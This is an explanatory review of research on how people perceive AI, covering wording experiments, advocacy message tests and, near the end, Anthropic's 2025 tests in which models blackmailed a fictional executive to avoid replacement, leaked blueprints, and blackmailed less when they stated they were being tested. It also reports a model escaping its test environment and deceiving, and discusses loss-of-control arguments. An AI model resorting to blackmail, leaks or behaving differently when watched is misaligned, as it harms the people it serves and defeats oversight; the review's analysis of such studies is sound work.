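No other team seems to have published a replication with these videos. The closest contrary result is in a conference poster, *Theory of Mind about Large Language Models* (Stone, 2025), which found that using human-like or computational metaphors in a news story made no difference to the mental capacities that 529 people attributed to language models. An experiment at New York University also found almost no effect when only the wording of a text changed.

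These results are compatible with the Princeton ones if people respond more to what a message claims than to the words it uses. A metaphor in a news story only hints that a chatbot has a mind, while the companion video's narrator told viewers outright that a chatbot cares about them. Similarly, in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, describing an AI as sentient made people see more mind in it than describing it as autonomous did. But a video also differs from a news story in length and in having pictures, and any of these differences could explain why the results differ.

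A more demanding lesson about how models work may change behaviour more than a video does. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) had people act as a language model in training by predicting words, imitating example answers and choosing the replies that a reward system would prefer. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI. Each of the 274 participants then talked with a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to Save the Children, give money for no stated cause, or book a featured hotel.

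The lesson cut the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If a chatbot would otherwise persuade half of its users, the lesson would lower that share to about 37%. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so a general loss of trust probably doesn't explain the difference.

Fan and colleagues also included examples of manipulation in the lesson and had participants produce persuasive messages themselves. The lesson may therefore have worked because it taught people about persuasion, and the material on word prediction may have added little. Resisting the chatbot was also not always the better choice, but the analysis counts a refusal to give to Save the Children as a success for the lesson, just like a refusal to hand over money for no reason.

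## The New York University reading experiment: human-like wording against plain wording

The Princeton videos made different claims about language models, so they can't show whether wording alone matters. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in an experiment led from New York University, reported in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They edited the same articles about AI into two versions, one with human-like wording and one with plain wording, and asked people for their views before and after reading one version.

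Between January and May 2026, the researchers used Prolific to recruit 900 people who lived in the United States and spoke English as their main language. Four groups of 200 people read seven or eight pages, in either human-like or plain wording, about either language models or recommendation systems (the programs that suggest what to watch on Netflix or buy on Amazon). A fifth group of 100 read explicit warnings about AI. Everyone took a nine-question reading test, and the researchers dropped anyone who got fewer than seven right, which left 815 people.

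The researchers edited the articles in two ways. They replaced verbs that people associate with humans, so that a model "processes" a problem instead of thinking about it. They also reworded descriptions of a model performing a task, so that people use the model to perform it. In one article, they changed a statement that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do" to say that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

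In a few places, the editing changed the claim as well as the words. The human-like article described a team at OpenAI whose job was to stop a future superintelligence from going rogue, while the plain article said the team was looking for ways to make very advanced models predictable and reliable. Such changes should, if anything, exaggerate the effect of wording on people's fear of losing control of AI.

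The plain version may also have been harder to read. Each version of the language-model articles had 200 readers, and 38 failed the reading test on the plain version, compared with 25 on the human-like version. This difference could be due to chance.

### What the researchers asked

The questions covered five subjects:

- who is responsible when AI contributes to harm: the user, the developer or deployer, or the AI system itself
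- whether humans could lose control of AI
- whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers, other experts and human company
- how far safety testing can prevent harm and failures
- whether AI is good or bad for society overall

This made 13 outcomes, one of which was an average of six others. For each, the researchers subtracted the plain group's change from the human-like group's change.

That subtraction is important because some questions were changed the second time to avoid repetition. For example, people were asked before reading whether they agreed that AI can influence opinions, and afterwards whether they agreed that humans may one day be unable to turn advanced AI off. Agreement with the statements about control fell in every group, presumably because the later ones were more extreme, so a fall in one group means little until we compare it with the fall in another.

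### Bayes factors

An ordinary significance test can't distinguish well between "the wording has no effect" and "we have too little data to tell", so the researchers used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

Suppose someone claims that a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and ten tosses give five heads. A fair coin gives exactly five heads 24.6% of the time, while a coin with the claimed bias does so 2.6% of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a Bayes factor of about 9 in favour of the fair coin. If the claim were 60% instead, the biased coin would give five heads 20.1% of the time, and the Bayes factor would be only 1.2. The same ten tosses are therefore good evidence against a bias as large as 80% but almost no evidence against one of 60%.

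Hou and colleagues treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence, a factor above 10 as strong evidence, and anything between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive. The table shows some of their factors for no effect over an effect, so a number below 1 means the data fit an effect better than no effect.

| Outcome | Both technologies | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the developer or deployer | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.6 |
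| Responsibility of the AI system | 7.3 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Loss of human control | 7.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 |
| Whether AI will match human teachers | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3.8 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 8.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| AI's overall effect on society | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.3 |

With both technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on six, including loss of control.

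### How small an effect can the experiment rule out?

As with the coin, the answer depends on how large an effect the researchers were looking for. They represented "some effect" as a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of half a point on a five-point scale. That implies about a one-in-three chance of a difference larger than half a point in either direction, which is a large effect to expect from changing verbs.

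The researchers also tried a bell curve half as wide. With this curve, the number of outcomes favouring no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The rest became inconclusive, and none became evidence for an effect. These figures don't really support the researchers' conclusion that their results were not very sensitive to the curve's width. They did not report this check for the pooled results, but halving the width should cut a factor by no more than about half, so at least eight of the 12 should still favour no effect.

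Loss of control is probably the most important outcome for anyone writing about AI safety, but the evidence on language models is limited. For these models, agreement fell by 0.29 points after the human-like articles and by 0.41 after the plain ones, so the human-like wording left people 0.12 points more worried than the plain wording did. The reported p-value implies that the true difference is probably between −0.03 and 0.27. For recommendation systems, the difference was 0.06 points in the opposite direction. The pooled result looks so reassuring partly because these two differences nearly cancel out.

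The subject of the articles mattered more than their wording. People who read about language models ended up about 0.37 points more worried about losing control than people who read about recommendation systems, whichever wording they saw.

### The explicit warnings

The group that read warnings was there to check that one reading session could change people's answers at all. The 97 people left in it after exclusions read excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and a report by the AI company Anthropic on tests in which models resorted to blackmail. The researchers did not edit these texts, so the human-like wording remained.

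After reading, this group's rating of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points, and its confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points. The Bayes factors in favour of a change were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. These figures compare only the group's own answers before and after reading. The other four groups became slightly more positive on both questions, so the warnings lowered both answers by about half a point relative to those groups.

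The same comparison changes the result for loss of control, which Hou and colleagues list as inconclusive for this group. Agreement fell by only 0.14 points among people who read the warnings, compared with about 0.35 among those who read about language models and 0.72 among those who read about recommendation systems. So the warnings probably did make people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been. But the gap between the warnings and the language-model articles, about 0.2 points, is no bigger than the largest wording effect consistent with the data, so the experiment can't show that content matters more than wording on this question.

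We can't tell from these results whether the warnings made people better informed, because the questions had no agreed right answers and nobody asked readers to distinguish well-supported warnings from weak ones.

The researchers also tested whether people repeat human-like wording they have read. Participants described a picture of someone talking to a chatbot before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases in their descriptions. The researchers found strong evidence that the wording of the articles about language models made no difference to participants' own wording. The result for the articles about recommendation systems was inconclusive.

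The group that read warnings used human-like phrases more often afterwards, and the researchers call the evidence strong. But the second picture differed from the first, and this analysis had no comparison group, so the new picture may have prompted some of those phrases.

### An earlier test of wording and trust

Inie, Druga and colleagues had already tested whether human-like wording makes people trust a product more (*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, 2024). They invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two personal assistants or two systems for giving legal information. Each of the 954 participants saw all eight pairs, with one product in each pair described in human-like wording and the other in plain wording. Participants said which product they would trust more or which would work better for its users. For example, a restaurant app "understands your dining preferences" in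 the human-like version and "creates a model of your dining inclinations" in the plain version.

When people chose for themselves, they picked the product with the human-like description 51% of the time. If we treat each choice as independent, the true figure is probably between 49.6% and 52.4%, so any general preference for human-like wording must be small.

There were exceptions. People preferred the human-like descriptions of the personal assistants in both rounds of the study, but they preferred a plain description of Judy, a system for informing juries, to one in which "digital neurons" digested court transcripts. Inie and colleagues ran many comparisons, so a few of these results may be due to chance. Still, it seems reasonable that a word like "understands" would appeal more in a description of an email assistant than in one of a system used in court.

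Participants' comments suggest they were mostly thinking about what could go wrong. One trusted a self-driving truck more than a self-driving bus because the truck would carry goods, not people.

Some comments also showed that the plain wording had misled participants. The researchers described an email assistant as running on "artificial intelligence" in one version and "automatic pattern matching" in the other. A participant who read the plain version said they would trust it with their data "more than any AI". Another thought a legal system would be more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, but the researchers had only renamed them "weighted networks". The researchers saw only a few such mistakes and didn't measure how common they were. Even so, anyone who rewrites a safety report in plain words should check that readers still know what it is about.

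### How much of the case against human-like wording survives?

Bender and Inie, two of the researchers behind the 2024 experiment, remain prominent critics of human-like wording. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), they argue that words such as "reasoning" and "lied" overstate what a system does, encourage misplaced trust and obscure who is responsible for the system. They prefer to describe what people use a system for.

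These experiments give little support to the part about trust, at least as a claim about the effect of reading a single description. Viewers of the Princeton companion video trusted a model's output less than viewers of the tool video did, even though the companion video went much further than using a human-like verb.

The critics may have a stronger case about the term "artificial intelligence" itself. Bender and Inie cite research in which people associated it with more competence than terms such as "decision support systems". Both versions of the New York University articles used "AI", so the experiment didn't test whether the name matters.

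In the New York University experiment, the pooled results favour no effect of human-like wording on how people ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer or the AI system. The experiment should have detected a shift if such wording led readers to blame the machine instead of the company. But the wording of a law can cause problems without changing anyone's opinion. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) gives the example of a rule under which "AI verifies identity". A better rule would name the contractor that runs the face-matching software, the developer that trained it and the thresholds it must meet. Neither experiment rules out this problem, because it concerns who has to do what under the law.

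Human-like wording may also mislead the experts who use it. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked researchers who named a piece of code UNDERSTAND and then believed that it understood something. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell applies the same criticism to today's systems. Neither experiment tested specialists, so the results don't address this concern either.

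A single session also can't measure the effect of long exposure. Suppose that each human-like article moves a reader by 0.02 points on a five-point scale, which is far too little for an experiment of this size to detect. A hundred articles would move that reader by two points if the effects simply added up, but hardly at all if each effect faded before the next article.

Participants had also been hearing human-like language about AI for years, and 89% of them had used a chatbot, so the experiment changed their total exposure to this language only slightly. To test the critics' claim properly, researchers would have to give people one wording or the other for months, perhaps in a news app, and then test them on well-supported and weak claims.

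Plain wording can be inaccurate as well. Describing the AI as a tool is accurate when a person decided what it should do, as when a shop uses a chatbot to answer questions about refunds. But if the chatbot pays a refund that nobody asked for, it would be false to say that the shop used the chatbot to pay it. "The chatbot paid a refund without being asked" is accurate and doesn't imply any feelings. Safety researchers are often interested in such cases.

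### Vocabulary and thesis

Human-like wording changed beliefs very little here because, apart from a few editing slips, both New York University versions made the same claims in different vocabulary. The companion video, which did change beliefs, had a thesis of its own.

The two teams also measured different beliefs. Only Chen and colleagues asked about mental capacities, so human-like wording could have led Hou and colleagues' readers to attribute more mental capacities to a language model without changing any of the 13 outcomes.

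Stone's poster, described in the previous section, helps to fill this gap, because it tested vocabulary and asked about mental capacities.

| What changed | Beliefs about the model's mind | Views on blame, control, testing and society |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | No difference (Stone) | Little or no effect (Hou and colleagues) |
| Thesis | Companion video raised ratings (Chen and colleagues) | Warnings made views of society and testing more negative (Hou and colleagues) |

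In both columns, the thesis had a clearer effect than the vocabulary. The comparison is rough because the materials ranged from a news story to a video with a cartoon robot, and no experiment has varied vocabulary and thesis separately with the same readers and questions.

Suppose a writer is reporting that a shop's chatbot misled customers about refunds. The table suggests that replacing "told customers" with "output text stating" will hardly change what readers believe. Adding that the chatbot did this to stop customers complaining makes a new claim about its goals, which could change readers' beliefs a good deal. The writer should therefore spend more time checking whether the evidence supports that claim than looking for a less human verb.

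## Message tests by advocates: less fear of takeover, or more public action

The Princeton and New York University teams wanted to know how messages change beliefs, while advocates test messages to find the ones that help their cause. Two groups have done this for opposite purposes. One wanted people to worry less about AI taking over the world, and the other wanted the public to demand laws that would make a takeover less likely.

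The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on research with 8,255 Americans. The institute, a non-profit that advises campaigners on how to talk about social issues, wants people to think less about takeover and more about biased AI systems and how to regulate them. Most participants (7,867) took part in three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. The institute also ran a pilot survey of 250 people, focus groups with 36 people in August 2023, and 100 short interviews, half in December 2022 and half in August 2024.

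### Four mindsets

The institute describes four common ways of thinking about AI, which it calls mindsets. One person can hold several of them.

- **AI as innovation.** Technology makes life easier, so AI is basically good.
- **AI versus humans.** AI stands apart from people and may replace them or make them lazy.
- **AI as a consumer product.** AI is a luxury that some people can afford and others can't.
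- **Bad actors.** AI itself is objective, so if it does harm, somebody must have misused it.

The institute thinks these mindsets keep people from noticing the harms that matter most. One of its examples is software that tells police where to patrol, based partly on past arrests. Because police have patrolled Black neighbourhoods more heavily, they have made more arrests there, and the software sends them back. This can happen without anyone intending it or any machine rebelling, so someone looking for a villain or a robot uprising will probably miss it.

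The "bad actors" mindset doesn't fit well with what chatbot users said about blame. In the survey by Zhan and colleagues, far more people blamed ChatGPT's designers or creators for misleading answers than blamed users. The difference may arise because Zhan's respondents were thinking of a chatbot they used themselves, while the institute was mostly interested in systems that officials and companies use to make decisions about other people.

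### A reassuring definition

The institute advises campaigners to define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in large amounts of data. It says they can then add that AI isn't conscious in the way humans are, but should not make that point without the definition.

The definition came from the pilot survey. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements about AI, such as "AI can develop a consciousness", and answered some unrelated questions. They then read one of five definitions, all about finding patterns in data, and rated the nine statements again. Afterwards, 21% (about 52 people) said their understanding of AI had changed. The share was highest among those who read the definition that mentioned consciousness.

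The FrameWorks Institute concludes from the second set of ratings that seeing such a definition improves people's understanding. The pilot can't show this, because everyone read a definition. Some people may have changed their ratings just because they were answering the same questions again. The definition also contained some of the answers. People who had just read that AI identifies patterns in data could easily agree that "AI is designed to search for patterns in data".

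The first large survey experiment was better suited to the question because some participants read a definition and others read nothing, but the published graphs don't include results for the definitions alone. Longer messages about the people behind AI systems reduced the belief that AI doesn't need humans, by 4% and 6%. The graphs show no effect larger than about 7% and no results on support for regulation, although the institute asked about it.

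Some of the changes also may not have been improvements. The institute counts the idea that AI is developing consciousness as a misconception. But the typical AI researcher in Dreksler's survey thought an AI system with subjective experience would probably exist by 2100, and the public was only slightly less sure. A message that convinced people AI could never become conscious would therefore move them further from the researchers' view.

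In the focus groups and interviews, some participants argued that AI thinks for itself and might one day take over. When they then read that AI is not conscious, they were "seemingly reassured", and the conversation moved on to how people can control the technology.

The institute doesn't report how many people this happened to. The messages in the first round of interviews didn't mention consciousness, so at most 86 people saw the statement in a focus group or interview, and only some of them feared a takeover. In the second round, the statement came with a passage about powerful companies or the people behind AI, which may be part of why people felt reassured.

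The institute warns that people who learn that AI works from data and lacks human failings may conclude that it is objective and free of error. It therefore recommends explaining in the same message how data can be biased.

### From "not conscious" to "under control"

The definition has another drawback, which the institute treats as a benefit. Reassured participants seem to have reasoned roughly like this:

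1. *AI is not conscious.* This is probably true of current systems, as the AI researchers in Dreksler's survey mostly thought, though nobody can prove it.
2. *So it has no goals.* This doesn't follow. A chess program feels nothing, but it works towards checkmate and blocks its opponent's attempts to prevent it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about safety: a completely unconscious system could be dangerous if it can tell when people are watching and adapt its behaviour.
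3. *So it can't act against its instructions.* This doesn't follow either, even if a system really has no goals. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that people can lose control of an AI that is merely unpredictable. A shop's chatbot that paid out refunds at random would be breaking its instructions without wanting anything.
4. *So people control it.* People can lose control even of an obedient system, by handing it important decisions and no longer checking them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts this as a loss of control too.

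The second step of the argument depends on confusing experience with agency, and the later steps have other faults. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which defines loss of control by whether people can reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model" and doesn't mention feelings. To find out whether a shop controls its chatbot, we would check what the chatbot has permission to do, who reviews its payments and whether someone can switch it off.

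Proof that an AI was conscious would raise serious moral questions, but it wouldn't show that the AI was out of control. A horse, for example, feels fear and pain but usually goes where its rider wants.

Whether an AI is conscious may still be evidence of how dangerous it is. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that consciousness and intelligence are independent in principle but seem to go together in animals. If there is a deep reason for this, a system's lack of consciousness would be some evidence that it lacks general intelligence, and so perhaps that it is less dangerous. But the link may just be an accident of how animals evolved.

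*Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) goes further and argues that provably non-conscious AI would reduce the risk of human extinction. An AI that believed it was conscious might decide that its welfare mattered more than everyone else's, and that killing all humans was therefore morally right. An AI with good reason to think it felt nothing could not reason this way. The paper accepts that safety and alignment problems would remain, and that people could still use such an AI in very dangerous ways. Its argument is also about AI that has been proven non-conscious, and nobody has proved this of today's chatbots.

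Some people make the inference without campaigners' help. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, by Rethink Priorities, asked 1,101 Americans whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and why. Of the 342 who disagreed, 8.8% wrote that AI would be under human control. Another 5% wrote that AI couldn't cause harm, typically because it isn't sentient or has no emotions. One person doubted that AI was a big problem because "I don't think that AI can have consciousness".

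These shares are small, about 30 and 17 people. Far more of those who disagreed (36%) said other problems mattered more. But people don't always write down every step of their reasoning, so more of them may accept the inference than mentioned it.

The same premise that reassures some people about AI can alarm others. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI risk, describes one argument that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious or resemble a human mind, so its methods might be beyond human imagination, which would make it harder to guard against. On its own, the premise does little to justify either reaction.

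Campaigners could keep the accurate part of the definition and add a sentence to prevent the bad inference. They could say, "AI isn't conscious the way people are. It can still do things that nobody intended, so the people who build and use it have to make sure they can stop it." This also keeps the emphasis on human responsibility, as the institute wants. Nobody seems to have tested such a message.

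### The case for reassurance, and its cost

The FrameWorks Institute has good reasons for its aim. Biased systems already affect who gets medical care and which families lose their children to foster care. People who think of AI as an unstoppable outside force may see no point in regulating it, and may not notice the companies and officials who decide how to use it. Some participants also feared a takeover because they thought AI had a humanlike mind of its own, and correcting that mistake is legitimate even if it makes people less afraid.

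The reasoning is weaker where it assumes that fear of catastrophe reduces concern about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested that assumption in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read about AI's immediate harms or benefits, or read nothing.

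The headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In one experiment, people who had read them also rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but a larger experiment the next month found no such effect. These results are good evidence that people can worry about both catastrophe and immediate harms. They are weaker evidence on whether talk of takeover dominates a conversation, which is closer to what the institute saw in its focus groups.

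Others would consider the reassurance itself a harm. In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and concentrate on present risks. The philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out to be healthy, because sending home one person with a heart attack is much worse. Similarly, wrongly dismissing a catastrophic risk would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously.

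Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very rough limit on an acceptable risk of extinction. If the institute's definition lowered someone's estimate of the risk from 5% to 0.01%, the new estimate would still be 1,000 times higher than that limit. The person would have become much calmer without having a good reason to ignore the risk.

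Price's principle is about how to act when a risk is small but terrible. It isn't a reason to believe the risk is larger than the evidence suggests, so it doesn't justify scaring people either. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says experts disagree about how likely a severe loss of control is. A well-informed reader should know about that disagreement, but a message that makes the danger sound like a simple misunderstanding leaves it out.

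The age of the fieldwork makes this omission more serious. The institute ran the pilot before the survey experiments began in July 2022, so the pilot seems to predate ChatGPT, which was released that November. The survey experiments were over by March 2023, and even the last interviews came before AI agents were in wide use. A definition based on finding patterns describes an agent that sends emails, runs code and makes payments much less well than it describes software that scores patients or predicts crime.

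The FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners published in August, updates the definition of AI by adding that it uses its patterns "to make predictions or support decisions", but still leaves out taking actions. The guide also advises against describing AI as if it had intentions or agency, and its sample message describes AI as "not an independent force". This advice is reasonable if "agency" implies a human-like will, but following it strictly would make it hard to describe a system that pursues a goal over several steps, and therefore to explain many safety findings.

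### Eighteen messages, ranked

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, had the opposite aim. They take extinction risk seriously but argue that warnings about it have not led the public to demand action, so they looked for themes that would. They hope that laws prompted by everyday harms, such as laws requiring independent audits and testing before release, would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.

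In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling.

A simple way to score such a test is to take the number of times people picked a message as most compelling, subtract the number of times they picked it as least compelling, and divide by the number of times it appeared. If a message appeared 100 times, and people picked it as most compelling 40 times and least compelling 10 times, it would score $(40-10)/100 = 0.3$.

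Of the six themes, jobs came first overall, children second and existential risk last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so the abstract's claim that it did worst "across all demographics" is too strong.

The method makes people compare messages, so they can't call everything compelling. But each question adds one point to one message and takes one from another, so some messages would have scored below zero even if all 18 had moved people deeply. A low score for existential risk therefore shows that people found the other themes more compelling, not that warnings of extinction have no effect. Explicit warnings did make readers in the New York University experiment more negative about AI.

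Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored badly largely because of one message, in which someone says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average was about zero. The extinction theme might also have scored higher with a better message.

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, but they didn't measure whether anyone did. Even the winning theme, jobs, may not lead people to act. Focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs, but they rarely connected their own job with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

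Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that the result occurs because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to dangers they have never experienced. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these tendencies shape reactions to AI.

### Compelling and accurate messages

The strategy openly relies on the availability heuristic, people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend vivid stories of present harms, "regardless of how common they may be". One of their examples is the suicide of a teenager who had talked to a chatbot. A parent who reads about such a case may start paying attention to a real danger, but may also greatly overestimate how common it is.

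People can care more about a risk without misjudging its size, so a mobilising message can be accurate. But participants only said how compelling they found the messages, so the test can't show which ones were accurate. The FrameWorks Institute did ask about beliefs, but its first large survey had eight statements about AI's nature and abilities, such as "AI does not need human input", and the institute considered all of them false. Someone who simply became more doubtful about anything AI could do would therefore have scored as better informed. Neither group asked people to distinguish well-supported reports of danger from weak ones.

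Arguments about extinction can persuade people who come to hear them. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people at a Harvard book talk in which Soares argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Their median estimate of the risk, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% before the talk to about 70% after it. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

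The audience chose to attend, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Nobody knows the true probability, so we can't say whether the newcomers became more accurate. But their confidence also rose the most, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale after about an hour. That is a large increase, given that the median AI researcher in a 2023 survey put the probability at 5%.

A real event may persuade people who are not persuaded by warnings from authorities. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups in July and August 2026. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with an account of an incident involving the AI platform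 Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and acted deceptively. Participants, most of whom had never heard of the incident, now found catastrophic risks plausible.

This approach at least gives people evidence they can examine. But the groups were small, and the script changed in other ways between rounds, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Participants also mentioned films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, perhaps because of a line in the new script acknowledging that the danger sounded like Hollywood. The findings don't show whether participants could distinguish what the model had done from what machines do in those films.

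## The 2025 blackmail tests and how the public read them

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with a system card, a report on how the model behaved in tests. Journalists singled out one test, set at a made-up company, in which the model often tried to blackmail the engineer who was about to replace it. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) gave a fuller account in June, covering 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers. The title is the company's term for a model that chooses to act against the organisation using it, although nobody told it to do harm.

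### The scene at Summit Bridge

In a demonstration, Claude Sonnet 3.6 played "Alex", an agent that read all the email at a fictional company called Summit Bridge and could send messages without approval. Its instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails showed that a new system with a more global outlook would replace Alex that day, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the switch, was having an affair. The model listed five options, including accepting the shutdown and asking Kyle to talk it over. It then sent him an email that hinted at the affair and gave him seven minutes to reconsider.

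For the main experiments, Anthropic gave the models the emails as plain text and ran each version 100 times per model. In one version, the model faced replacement and had a goal that clashed with the company's plans. In another, it faced replacement but had no assigned goal, and the emails described its successor as having the same priorities. A third version kept the conflicting goal but guaranteed that the model would not be replaced. It tested whether the model would leak confidential blueprints to a competitor.

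| Model | Blackmail: goal clash and replacement | Blackmail: replacement only | Leak: goal clash only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| Average of all 16 models | 62% | 33% | 60% |

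When the researchers removed both the threat and the clash of goals, no model blackmailed anyone, even though the models still knew about the affair.

### What the percentages measure

Anthropic had rewritten the scenario repeatedly to make Claude Sonnet 3.6 and Claude Opus 4 more likely to misbehave. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that nobody could reach the chief executive in time, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. Blackmail therefore looked like the only option that would work. The company discloses this and also warns that the prompts put the affair and the shutdown so close together that models may have used the affair just because it was there. At the time, Anthropic knew of no such case outside its tests.

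The 96% figure for Claude Opus 4 is how often it blackmailed in a situation that the researchers had built to produce blackmail. The rate in ordinary use also depends on how often such situations arise, which nobody knows and the tests could not have measured. If, hypothetically, one arose once in a million office tasks, the chance that any one task ended in blackmail would be 0.96 in a million. Companies running 100 million such tasks a year could still expect about 96 attempts.

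In a separate experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to work out whether it was in an evaluation or in real use before acting. Across 500 runs, it wrote that the situation was real in 21.4% and that it was a test in 64.8%, and it didn't commit to either answer in the rest. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs it called real, but in only 6.5% of those it called a test.

These percentages are equal to 59 and 21 runs. Even if the model had blackmailed in all 69 uncommitted runs, the total would be 149 out of 500, or 30%. It blackmailed in at least 86% of runs when it wasn't asked to consider whether it was in a test, so asking apparently made blackmail much rarer.

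Anthropic infers that more realistic scenarios might produce more misbehaviour. That is possible, but the comparison relies on the model's own statements about whether the scenario was real. Something in a particular run may have led it both to call the scenario real and to blackmail Kyle. The company also concedes that what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

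### What the news reports left out

The BBC's *AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed* (2025) covered the system card in May. Anyone who saw only the headline could think the blackmail had happened at a real company. Further down, the BBC explained that the company was fictional and that the model could choose only between blackmail and replacement. With more options, the model strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to managers. The BBC said the blackmail happened "often" but gave no rate.

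In *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, Nolan (2025) reported the June study for Fortune and quoted the researchers on the forced choice. She left out the difference between runs where the model's output described the scenario as real and runs where it described it as a test. She also gave DeepSeek-R1's 79% as the lowest rate, although seven of the 16 models scored lower. The error may have come from a chart near the top of Anthropic's page, which shows only five models, with DeepSeek-R1 the lowest.

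Live Science's *Threaten an AI chatbot and it will lie, cheat* (2025) put the limits of Anthropic's study near the end and reported two of the results slightly differently. Anthropic had measured what Claude stated about its situation, but Live Science wrote that the model misbehaved more when it "believed" the situation was real. It also gave Llama 4 Maverick's blackmail rate as 12% without explaining that the model had not blackmailed anyone until the researchers added to its prompt.

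The most important limit takes very little space. Lawfare managed it in a clause, writing that the models tried to commit crimes at least when they had reason to believe that "alternative ethical strategies would fail". Another outlet put the forced choice in its headline, *Anthropic made LLMs choose between failing and misbehaving and they blackmailed executives*. (The article underneath reported that all the models committed blackmail, which again overlooks the change to Llama's prompt.)

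### "It only predicts text"

Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) includes two popular readings of such tests. It describes chatbots as "improv machines" that produce statistically likely words, and it also reports Geoffrey Hinton's view that they "want to survive like we do".

The sceptical reading, written out as an argument, has three premises and a conclusion:

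1. A language model only predicts text.
2. Something that only predicts text has no aims.
3. Deception requires an aim.
4. So a language model can't deceive anyone.

The first premise is true of each step, but it leaves out what a product does with the text, as Lin's distinction between training and the deployed system implies. In the Summit Bridge test, for example, the system turned the predicted words into emails to Kyle.

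The second premise is harder to judge. GPT-4.1 blackmailed Kyle in 80% of runs when it had a goal to protect and in none when it didn't. We would expect this from a system with an aim, but also from an improviser continuing a story about an AI with a mission, who would change the story if someone removed the mission.

Whether the model has an aim or plays a character who has one makes no difference to Kyle, but it matters for predicting what the model will do next. A lasting aim should also show up in unrelated situations, while a role should end with the scenario. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 with eight different goals, including pairs of opposites, the model leaked blueprints under every goal, in 2% to 84% of runs. This suggests that whatever aim the model had in those runs came mostly from its instructions.

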